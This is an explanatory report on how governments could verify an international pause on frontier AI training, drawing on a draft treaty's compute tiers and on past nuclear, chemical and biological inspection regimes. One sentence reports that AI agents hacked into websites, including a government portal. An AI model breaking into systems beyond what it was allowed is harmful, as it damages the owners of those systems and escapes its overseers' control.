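# How governments could oversee an international pause on AI, and how that oversight could be kept in check

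## What a pause treaty would restrict and what its overseers would have to show

A pause treaty is a binding agreement between states to stop training AI systems above an agreed limit, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. No such treaty is in force, and in November 2026 President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "globalist regulation" of AI in any form (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of such a treaty. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft's central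 rule is that nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Much of the rest covers how governments could know whether others were keeping the rule.

### How a frontier model is made, and why chips are the handle

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts as a huge set of numbers, called weights, that do nothing useful yet. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the model's errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical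 problems. Using the finished model, whether to answer a question or carry out a task, is called inference.

Training and inference both consume compute, the computing work that AI chips do. Compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point for comparing AI chips, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, a single chip would need more than 300 years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that about 30 models had exceeded that size by 2025. Ten thousand H100s would need about twelve days for the same run, and in practice longer, since no large cluster runs at its peak speed. The chips also need buildings with enough power and cooling to run them.

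Proposals usually control AI through compute because code and ideas are easy to copy and hide, whereas AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier work needs thousands of them. The chips also come from a narrow supply chain. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that TSMC uses.

Limiting training compute would give overseers less control over AI progress than it would have a few years ago. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra compute when a model is used, and less to larger pre-training runs. Developers can also train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. This makes it easier to spread existing capabilities, although it cannot by itself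 produce a model more capable than the best existing one. New methods also let developers spread a training run over several sites. A limit on large training runs would still cover how companies build frontier models from scratch, but not every route to a more capable system.

### Four things called a pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It saw little value in stopping alone, which a company could do immediately, because that would mainly change who leads. Antitrust law might forbid companies from agreeing on a pause among themselves, as Felstead (2026) pointed out in the legal publication Lawfare.

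A national moratorium binds every developer in one country. US Representative Yassamin Ansari asked for something like this in November 2026, when she urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in around six months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes twelve months for a rival that starts six months behind, because a follower gets much of its progress from the leader's discoveries and slows down as the gap closes. Both the lag and the catch-up time are scenario inputs in Gan's model, so the two estimates differ because of their assumptions, not because of new measurements. Under either estimate, the other country is ahead by the time the moratorium ends.

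A ban on superintelligence until stated conditions are met is a different kind of demand. The best-known version is a statement organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It asks for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development can proceed safely, and strong public support. In the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a moratorium in the usual sense.

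A treaty limit on training would be easier to check than the superintelligence ban. An inspector with enough access to a data centre can estimate how many operations a training run has used, but nobody can establish there that the model being trained will turn out superintelligent. The two restrictions are compatible, and the MIRI draft contains both. Its first article prohibits superintelligence, and its training limits give the parties a quantity they can measure.

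### Why stop at all, and why not

The main argument for a pause is that people could lose control of AI systems and have no clear way to regain it. Scher and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible result of superintelligence. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put at least a 10% chance on an outcome about that bad if AI comes to outperform people at every task. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) adds the risks of misuse (new biological weapons, large cyberattacks), war between states that fear losing the AI race, and an extreme concentration of power in whoever wins it.

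People disagree about how close any of this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI's agents have since hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and that other laboratories have reported similar incidents. These are serious failures of containment, but they fall well short of a system that no one can control. Some critics reject the premise altogether. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) cites the group's own research to dispute the claim that self-improving software leads to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

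Other objections apply even if the danger is real. A pause gives up benefits in medicine, science and education. How much is lost depends on the limit, since a cap on new training that leaves finished models running gives up only future benefits. US officials and technology executives argue that any slowdown would give China a decisive advantage, and some in the industry and the White House suspect that safety is a pretext for slowing rivals, as Geo News (2026) reported. Enforcement would also concentrate a good deal of power, which a pause is partly meant to prevent.

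### The assurance problem

The objection about China assumes that a rival would cheat and that it would get away with it. An example with two states separates these assumptions. Each state either stops training or continues, and the table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, using invented numbers.

| | The rival stops | The rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| This state stops | 4 | 0 |
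| This state carries on | 3 | 2 |

A joint stop is the best result for both governments, and stopping alone is the worst result for the one that does it, so each government's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to have stopped. If it puts that probability at *p*, then stopping is worth 4*p* on average and carrying on is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Stopping is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. Two governments that both want the pause can therefore end up racing because each is only 60% sure that the other has stopped. Evidence that the other has stopped solves this assurance problem by raising *p* above the threshold.

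If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, each state would most like to carry on while its rival pauses. This is the prisoner's dilemma, where each state does better by carrying on whatever its rival does, so trust no longer helps. Inspection can still make the agreement hold by removing the advantage of cheating. If inspectors catch a secret programme with probability *d*, early enough for the rival to resume training, the cheat gets 2 when caught and 5 when not. That averages 5 − 3*d*, which is less than the 4 from an honest pause when *d* exceeds one third. A fairly modest chance of detection can therefore be enough, provided that detection comes in time and the gains from cheating are not too large.

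A central question in the debate is whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. This conclusion follows quickly because the formula has no term for catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) includes catastrophe and finds a trust dilemma, like the one in the table above, in which a state would defect only if it believed that another was defecting. Verification would then mainly serve to establish initial trust, which would grow as states watched each other comply.

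Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) derive both games from one model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and vary how much a state fears that catastrophe, how large the leader's advantage is and how much the winner gains. When the fear is great enough, both sides pause without any help. When it is weaker, each will pause if it trusts the other. When it is weaker still and the two are nearly level, both race. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The paper concedes that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present. Its claim that the room is growing rests on statements and opinion polls, which are only indirect evidence of how a defence ministry would decide.

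Overseers would have to detect violations early enough for other countries to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification stabilizes an agreement by letting the other side respond to a detected violation at once, before the violator builds a large lead. Gan adds that this gets harder over time if countries keep installing chips during the pause, because a violator then needs fewer months to reach the capability level at which the pause froze development. In his illustrative calibration, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under 6 after two years. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that late in a race to advanced AI, knowing that a rival is about to succeed could itself set off a reckless sprint. A treaty would therefore be easier to uphold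 if it began while both sides were still far from dangerous systems.

### The five questions

Overseers would have to answer five questions, and go on answering them for as long as the pause lasted.

Overseers would first have to establish where the chips are, because they cannot inspect a site they do not know about. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that frontier data centres draw as much power as small cities and are easy to follow by satellite. That is true of the largest data centres, but overseers would also have to show that the chips they have found account for all the chips factories have made, except for a number too small to matter.

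From above, a data centre serving customers looks much like one training a prohibited model. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors with access to hardware, projects and staff could make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the second assumes that states let the inspectors in.

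Research can weaken a limit on training compute even if everyone obeys it, because better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues expect models trained right at their limit to be better, perhaps much better, by the time a treaty takes effect. They would therefore restrict some research too, though proving that scientists have stopped working on an idea is much harder than counting chips.

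Someone must also decide that a violation has occurred and respond in time. Detection deters very little if governments doubt that anyone would act on it. According to MIRI's summary, the responses in the draft range from extra monitoring and sanctions to targeted military strikes as a last resort.

The inspectors would also need oversight, because they would hold other countries' secrets and could stop very expensive projects. The draft treaty lets the United States and China veto decisions of its technical body. This restrains the inspectors but does less to restrain the two governments that hold the veto.

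### Two conflicts

Answering these questions conflicts with two things that states and citizens have reason to protect, the first of which is state secrecy. An inspector who reads a laboratory's code to confirm that a run is permitted also learns how the laboratory trains its models, and chips used for customers may also be used by an army. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency it needs can threaten security. Gan's own model includes only the resources used for monitoring, not this security risk, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it is.

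The treaty would also restrict the freedom of the people who live under it. Companies and researchers train AI models, so each government that signs would need powers over its own population. Barnett and colleagues list measures such as tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, monitoring their computers, and limiting sales of powerful consumer hardware. They call this a significant expansion of governmental authority, but argue that controlling dangerous AI after its release would take far more invasive measures. They hope to exempt ordinary consumer computers, but if research makes it possible to train a dangerous model with little compute, the search for violations would move from data centres into homes and offices.

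## What nuclear, chemical and biological treaties show about inspection

Governments have argued since 1946 about letting foreign inspectors into sensitive places. The agreements they reached or failed to reach differ in what inspectors may see, how often they may visit and what happens when they find something. Each tried a particular way of checking a rival, and most lasted long enough for its weaknesses to become clear, though no single one is a model for an AI pause.

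### Owning the dangerous plants

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but gave up. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, gives their unanimous conclusion that a ban on the bomb policed only by inspectors offered no prospect of security.

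Peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps, so an inspector would have to judge what the operator intended. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, and thought inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists and probably students. They doubted that able people would want such a job. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and would struggle to search for types of factory it didn't know about. Finally, they worried about the assurance problem, in which a country that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

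They proposed an international authority that would own and run the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Any national plant of these kinds would then be a violation, whatever its purpose, and other countries would learn of it early enough to act. Governments and companies could keep the safer activities, using fuel "denatured" with contaminants that would make it hard to turn into a bomb. The plan depended on technical forecasts, some of which turned out badly. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, notes that 25 years later nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice, and prospectors had found uranium in unexpected places.

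Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, changed it. After mining executives objected to international ownership, his team replaced ownership of ore in the ground with the weaker term "dominion". He also added punishments that no Security Council member could veto, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded by proposing to ban atomic weapons first and consider controls afterwards.

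The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. International ownership would have put foreigners in charge of part of its economy, and Gromyko called the idea "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Without the veto, the Soviet Union would have faced a body in which most countries sided with Washington. Other countries would also have had to open up their mines and plants first, while the United States kept making bombs until a later stage that the plan left undecided. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, called this a device for preserving the American monopoly.

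The Soviet Union resisted most inspection, but not all of it. In November 1946, Stalin approved a call for inspection bodies after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification, according to papers from Stalin's files described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. According to Wu, Soviet negotiators would accept periodic visits to declared plants but offered almost nothing for finding undeclared ones. At the end of December, the UN commission approved Baruch's proposals with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the proposals from going further.

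The Baruch Plan was a poor test of international ownership, because Stalin probably did not want any agreement. He had launched a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and decades later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The dispute over timing is more instructive for AI. A pause that froze an American lead would look to China much as the Baruch Plan looked to Moscow, however fair its inspection rules were.

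### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had not agreed on a system of verification. The moratorium lasted until 30 August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced it was testing again. Within a week it had carried out three tests, and President Kennedy had ordered American underground testing to resume.

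The negotiators' main difficulty was underground nuclear tests, because seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake without visiting the site. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official account of the American records, describes the two sides' haggling over the number of visits. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, often said that three a year were enough and that more would amount to spying. In December 1962 he believed he was accepting an American offer of two to four. The US negotiator, Arthur Dean, said he had mentioned eight to ten, in informal conversations without an interpreter.

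Ten private meetings followed in January 1963. The Soviet side handed over a list of 73 seismic stations, and the Americans suggested sites for automatic recording stations on Soviet soil, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet side ended the talks on 31 January. The Americans later lowered their demand to seven inspections, while the Soviet limit stayed at three, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that spring. The United States argued that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons, but according to the article, better seismology had made the demand look unwarranted.

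Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could live with. Neither came from a seismologist. An invented example shows how much room there was for judgement. Suppose a year brings 35 suspicious tremors, five of them secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which to visit. Three visits would have a 38% chance of catching at least one test, and seven visits would have a 70% chance. Better seismology would raise both figures by pointing inspectors to the most likely sites. But whether 38% is enough depends on what a cheat stands to gain, and instruments can't measure that.

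In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the three inspections he had offered. The treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside, but allowed underground tests. The superpowers kept even this narrower ban only loosely. Gases from their underground tests sometimes drifted across borders, and the National Security Archive (2013) describes how both escaped public criticism over possible breaches. A treaty banning all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996, and the United States has signed but never ratified it (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet*, 2017). If negotiators of an AI pause could not agree on site visits, they might likewise limit only what satellites and electricity records reveal.

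### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries keep their own nuclear plants under this system, which is close to the arrangement that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had rejected. The Soviet Union had suggested much the same in 1947. A French adviser at the early talks wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the Soviet proposal closely resembled the later treaty.

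The agency's checks, called safeguards, start with a declaration in which the state reports what nuclear material it has and how its plants are laid out. Inspectors compare the reported layouts with the buildings. The operator then keeps accounts of the material in each part of a plant. If an area starts the period with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 45, it should end with 105. If the operator measures only 104, one kilogram is unaccounted for, because of either a measurement error or a diversion.

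The IAEA decides how large a discrepancy matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb, allowing for losses in production. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The timeliness goal is how quickly inspectors should be able to notice that such an amount is missing. It is one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work before it can be used in a weapon.

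Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, so inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. A camera records whether anyone has moved the container. Seals and cameras matter most at big plants, where accounting is too imprecise by itself. A plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

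The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. But it checks only specified items in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, and only selected facilities from those offered by the five recognised nuclear states. The IAEA has also complained that its funding lags behind the demand for its work.

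### What Iraq left out of its declaration

Iraq was a member of the NPT throughout the 1980s. Inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium elsewhere, including in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. The inspectors' ordinary work was to check what a state had declared, and in practice they did not search for anything else.

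This changed after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council's ceasefire terms gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, an inspection team drawing partly on intelligence from governments photographed trucks carrying away large parts of machines that use huge magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as the team took the photographs. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient, and few analysts had expected anyone to revive it. The 1946 consultants had worried that inspectors might not know of a new technique, but inspectors can also miss an old one that most experts have dismissed.

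The IAEA's governing board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states may choose to sign. Those that sign must also declare their uranium mines, their research on making nuclear fuel and their manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of material that should not be there. By the IAEA's count, the number of states with a protocol in force rose by about a third in a decade, to 136. For 46 countries with full safeguards but no protocol, the agency concluded only that the declared material remained in peaceful use, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). It could not confirm that they had nothing undeclared.

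North Korea shows the limits of detection, because inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium but no government found a means of making the country comply that it was willing to use. In 1992 the IAEA's sample analysis suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to see two further sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that withdrawal, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors have not been able to apply any safeguards there since April 2009.

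### Quotas, factory gates and expiry dates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. A total ban made checking simpler, since a single missile would prove a violation. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the five after that. Each could also station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what came out.

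The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had no end date, but its negotiators allowed inspections to lapse in 2001. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, the two governments no longer had an inspection system. The old inspections might not have settled the dispute, because they covered listed sites and the dispute was about how far a missile could fly. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

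New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Since both sides kept large forces, inspectors had to count warheads. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places holding only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted the objects on its front section. The host could cover these objects to hide the warheads' design. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved, so each inspection was a spot check on a record that both already had.

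The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic halted them in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia barred inspectors in August 2022, citing Western sanctions and travel restrictions, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. The United States called the suspension legally invalid but could not compel Russia to admit inspectors. It could only withhold its own data and rely on satellites and other intelligence. The treaty allowed a single extension, which the parties had used in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, so neither country now has a treaty right to inspect the other's strategic weapons.

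Inspectors had found no cheating when Russia barred them. The visits ended because relations collapsed over the war in Ukraine, which was unrelated to warhead counts. A crisis over Taiwan, for example, could similarly disrupt inspections under an AI treaty between the United States and China. Each side would therefore need a way to monitor the other that did not depend on its continued goodwill.

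### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors more access on paper than any of the nuclear treaties. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, finishing in July 2023. It also visits more than 200 private chemical plants in a normal year to confirm that they are not making weapons.

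The convention provides for challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse, though it may shield items unrelated to the accusation. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect looks innocent and may demand an inspection in return. The lack of a request is hardest to explain in Syria's case. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. Member states pursued the case through fact-finding missions and a new investigative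 team, but none requested a challenge inspection.

Years without a request for an inspection cannot show whether the mere threat of one deters cheating, as supporters can argue it does. Under New START, by contrast, each side inspected the other many times a year without accusing it of anything, because the visits were part of a quota. This suggests that an AI treaty should give each party a yearly allowance of short-notice visits and expect it to use them, so that a visit to a suspicious site does not start a diplomatic crisis.

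### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then broke it on a large scale through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth within months, but President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

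Negotiators began trying in 1995 to add a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2001 they had a draft that combined declarations of relevant laboratories with visits to them and investigations of suspected violations. That July the United States rejected it. American officials argued that the measures would expose the country's defensive research and its companies' trade secrets without catching a determined cheat. Other governments also had objections, especially over export controls, but the negotiations required consensus and could not continue without American support.

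The technical complaint was serious. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, a few cells can replace a destroyed stock, and a laboratory can clean up before visitors arrive. Biology has no equivalent of the eight kilograms of plutonium that a nuclear inspector could find missing from the accounts. The protocol's defenders argued that a violator would have the added difficulty of keeping a false declaration consistent, and that the alternative was no checking at all. They did not claim that visits would catch everything. Sverdlovsk gives their argument some force, since an agreed right to investigate would have made the story about meat harder to sustain for 13 years.

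### Iran: a working inspection system and a broken deal

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 combined nearly every technique described above. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The US government estimated that this increased the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors tracked uranium from the mine onwards and monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret plant would have needed secret supplies of both uranium and parts. If Iran objected to a visit, a dispute procedure had to resolve the matter within 24 days, which critics considered long enough to hide small-scale work.

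The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. President Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms: several limits expired after 10 to 15 years, and missiles were not covered. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed many of the IAEA's cameras in 2022. By June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. That month Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors lost access to the sites and could no longer confirm where the uranium was. UN sanctions returned in September.

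Defenders of the Iran deal point out that Iran was further from a bomb under inspection than at any time afterwards. Opponents answer that Iran would have been free to enrich uranium on a large scale once the limits expired. Both can be right, because they disagree about what the agreement was worth, not whether Iran complied with it. Verification cannot stop a party from abandoning an agreement that it comes to see as a bad bargain.

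### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty work?

Critics of an AI treaty often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. There were five recognised nuclear-armed states when it began, and the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* counts four more since: India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. It argues that states that badly wanted a bomb built one despite the treaty, and that American power was the main reason others did not. In its account, allies such as Japan and South Korea went without the bomb because the United States promised to defend them, and both now discuss nuclear weapons more openly as they come to doubt that promise.

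India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Israel, by most accounts, had a usable weapon by 1967, before the treaty opened for signature. North Korea is the only state that joined and then built a bomb. The treaty still has an obvious gap, because the states most determined to build a bomb can decline to join. For AI the gap could be worse, since one country outside the agreement might be enough to produce the system that the others fear.

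The main reply is that far more states were once expected to build nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory. But a forecast is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty, and Kennedy had reasons to make the danger sound large.

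Alliances clearly mattered. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons work, and it had leverage because both relied on its protection. Alliances explain much less about Sweden or Brazil, which also had nuclear ambitions but no American guarantee of that kind. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, now inspect each other through a joint agency, as Hiroshima for Peace notes. The treaty probably did most for countries willing to go without the bomb as long as their neighbours did, because they could learn from inspections whether their neighbours were keeping to it.

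An AI pause could not rely on alliances in the same way. American protection can discourage South Korea or Japan from building nuclear weapons, but the states that most need restraining in AI are the United States and China, and neither has a protector. A pause would therefore have to depend more on mutual inspection than the NPT does.

### What carries over to AI

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was feasible in principle because atomic energy needed uranium. Its consultants said the problem would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Advanced AI chips are currently more like uranium than clay, since only a few companies can make them. Inspectors could account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium, by comparing what factories shipped with what is in data centres. They could also watch factory gates, as American and Soviet inspectors did at Votkinsk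 and Magna. The largest data centres are also much easier to find than fermenters.

The comparison with uranium may not last. Scher and colleagues warn that the supply bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement is delayed. Physics will keep uranium indispensable, but better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips a given model needs.

Inspectors would also have much less time to detect a violation than they do with nuclear material. At peak speed, 10,000 H100 chips would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, and 1,000 would reach it in about twelve days. An inspector who visited once a month, which is often enough for plutonium, could arrive after the run had finished. Any timeliness goal for AI would have to depend on how many chips a state could keep outside continuous monitoring.

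Inspectors can detect diverted plutonium by checking whether any is missing. That method fails for AI models, because copying a model leaves the original in place. Deleting a model also doesn't show that no other copies exist, whereas a destroyed missile is gone for good. Inspectors could therefore check the chips and the training runs that produce new models, but they would have very little hope of recovering a model once it had leaked.

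The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent because AI, like biology, is dual-use almost everywhere. Hospitals, banks and armies use the same chips, and developing a research idea requires no special building. Limits on large training runs resemble nuclear safeguards, because both involve a few big sites and something inspectors can count. Research limits are more like the convention, so treaty designers should expect much less certainty from them.

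Private companies also own most of the facilities that AI inspectors would need to enter. New START covered weapons that belonged to governments, so a defence ministry could order its sites to admit inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide, since its members had to pass laws binding their own companies before inspectors could visit commercial plants. However, those plants mostly make ordinary products, and an inspection might reveal a trade secret, whereas a frontier AI laboratory's methods may be both its main commercial asset and a military advantage for its country.

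Daley points to a strategic difference between nuclear weapons and AI that no inspection technique removes. Some nuclear agreements rested on parity, where each side could destroy the other and neither expected to escape that threat. If a large enough lead in AI brings lasting dominance, the leader has much less reason to accept limits, or even to let a rival see how far ahead it is.

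## Choosing what to prohibit, what to monitor and what to leave alone

Whoever drafts a pause treaty first has to find a quantity to limit that rises with the danger from AI and that a suspicious foreign inspector can measure. A treaty that banned "dangerous AI" would leave inspectors arguing over what counts as dangerous. Arms control negotiators have often avoided such arguments by agreeing on a quantity. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships required the naval powers to scrap dozens of them.

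The usual choice is the number of operations in a training run, which an inspector can estimate by multiplying four things:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach, is the hardest to observe because it depends on the software. An inspector who knows only the chips and the hours can calculate a maximum by assuming full speed. *Thomson* (2026), which describes further training of existing models for "sovereign AI", shows how much the assumed utilisation matters. Its developers measured utilisation at each stage and estimated that their larger model had taken about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. Assuming full speed would have given 7.1 × 10^23, and assuming 30% utilisation throughout would have given about 2.1 × 10^23.

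A limit therefore needs a rule for counting operations as well as a number. Chips can do more operations per second if they use shorter, less precise numbers. The MIRI draft counts either the operations performed or their equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so a developer could not reduce the count by changing the precision.

### The tiers in the MIRI draft

Under the draft, anyone may train a model using fewer than 10^22 operations without telling the treaty body. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the government must report the plan in advance and give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to the code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can test the model during training and order a halt if it shows worrying abilities.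 Runs above 10^24 are illegal, although the technical body can make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Existing models have a separate limit of 10^23 operations of further training, because a developer could otherwise download a powerful published model and keep improving it.

The draft also prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as together if they share a site, have a fast enough connection or work jointly on one task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many.

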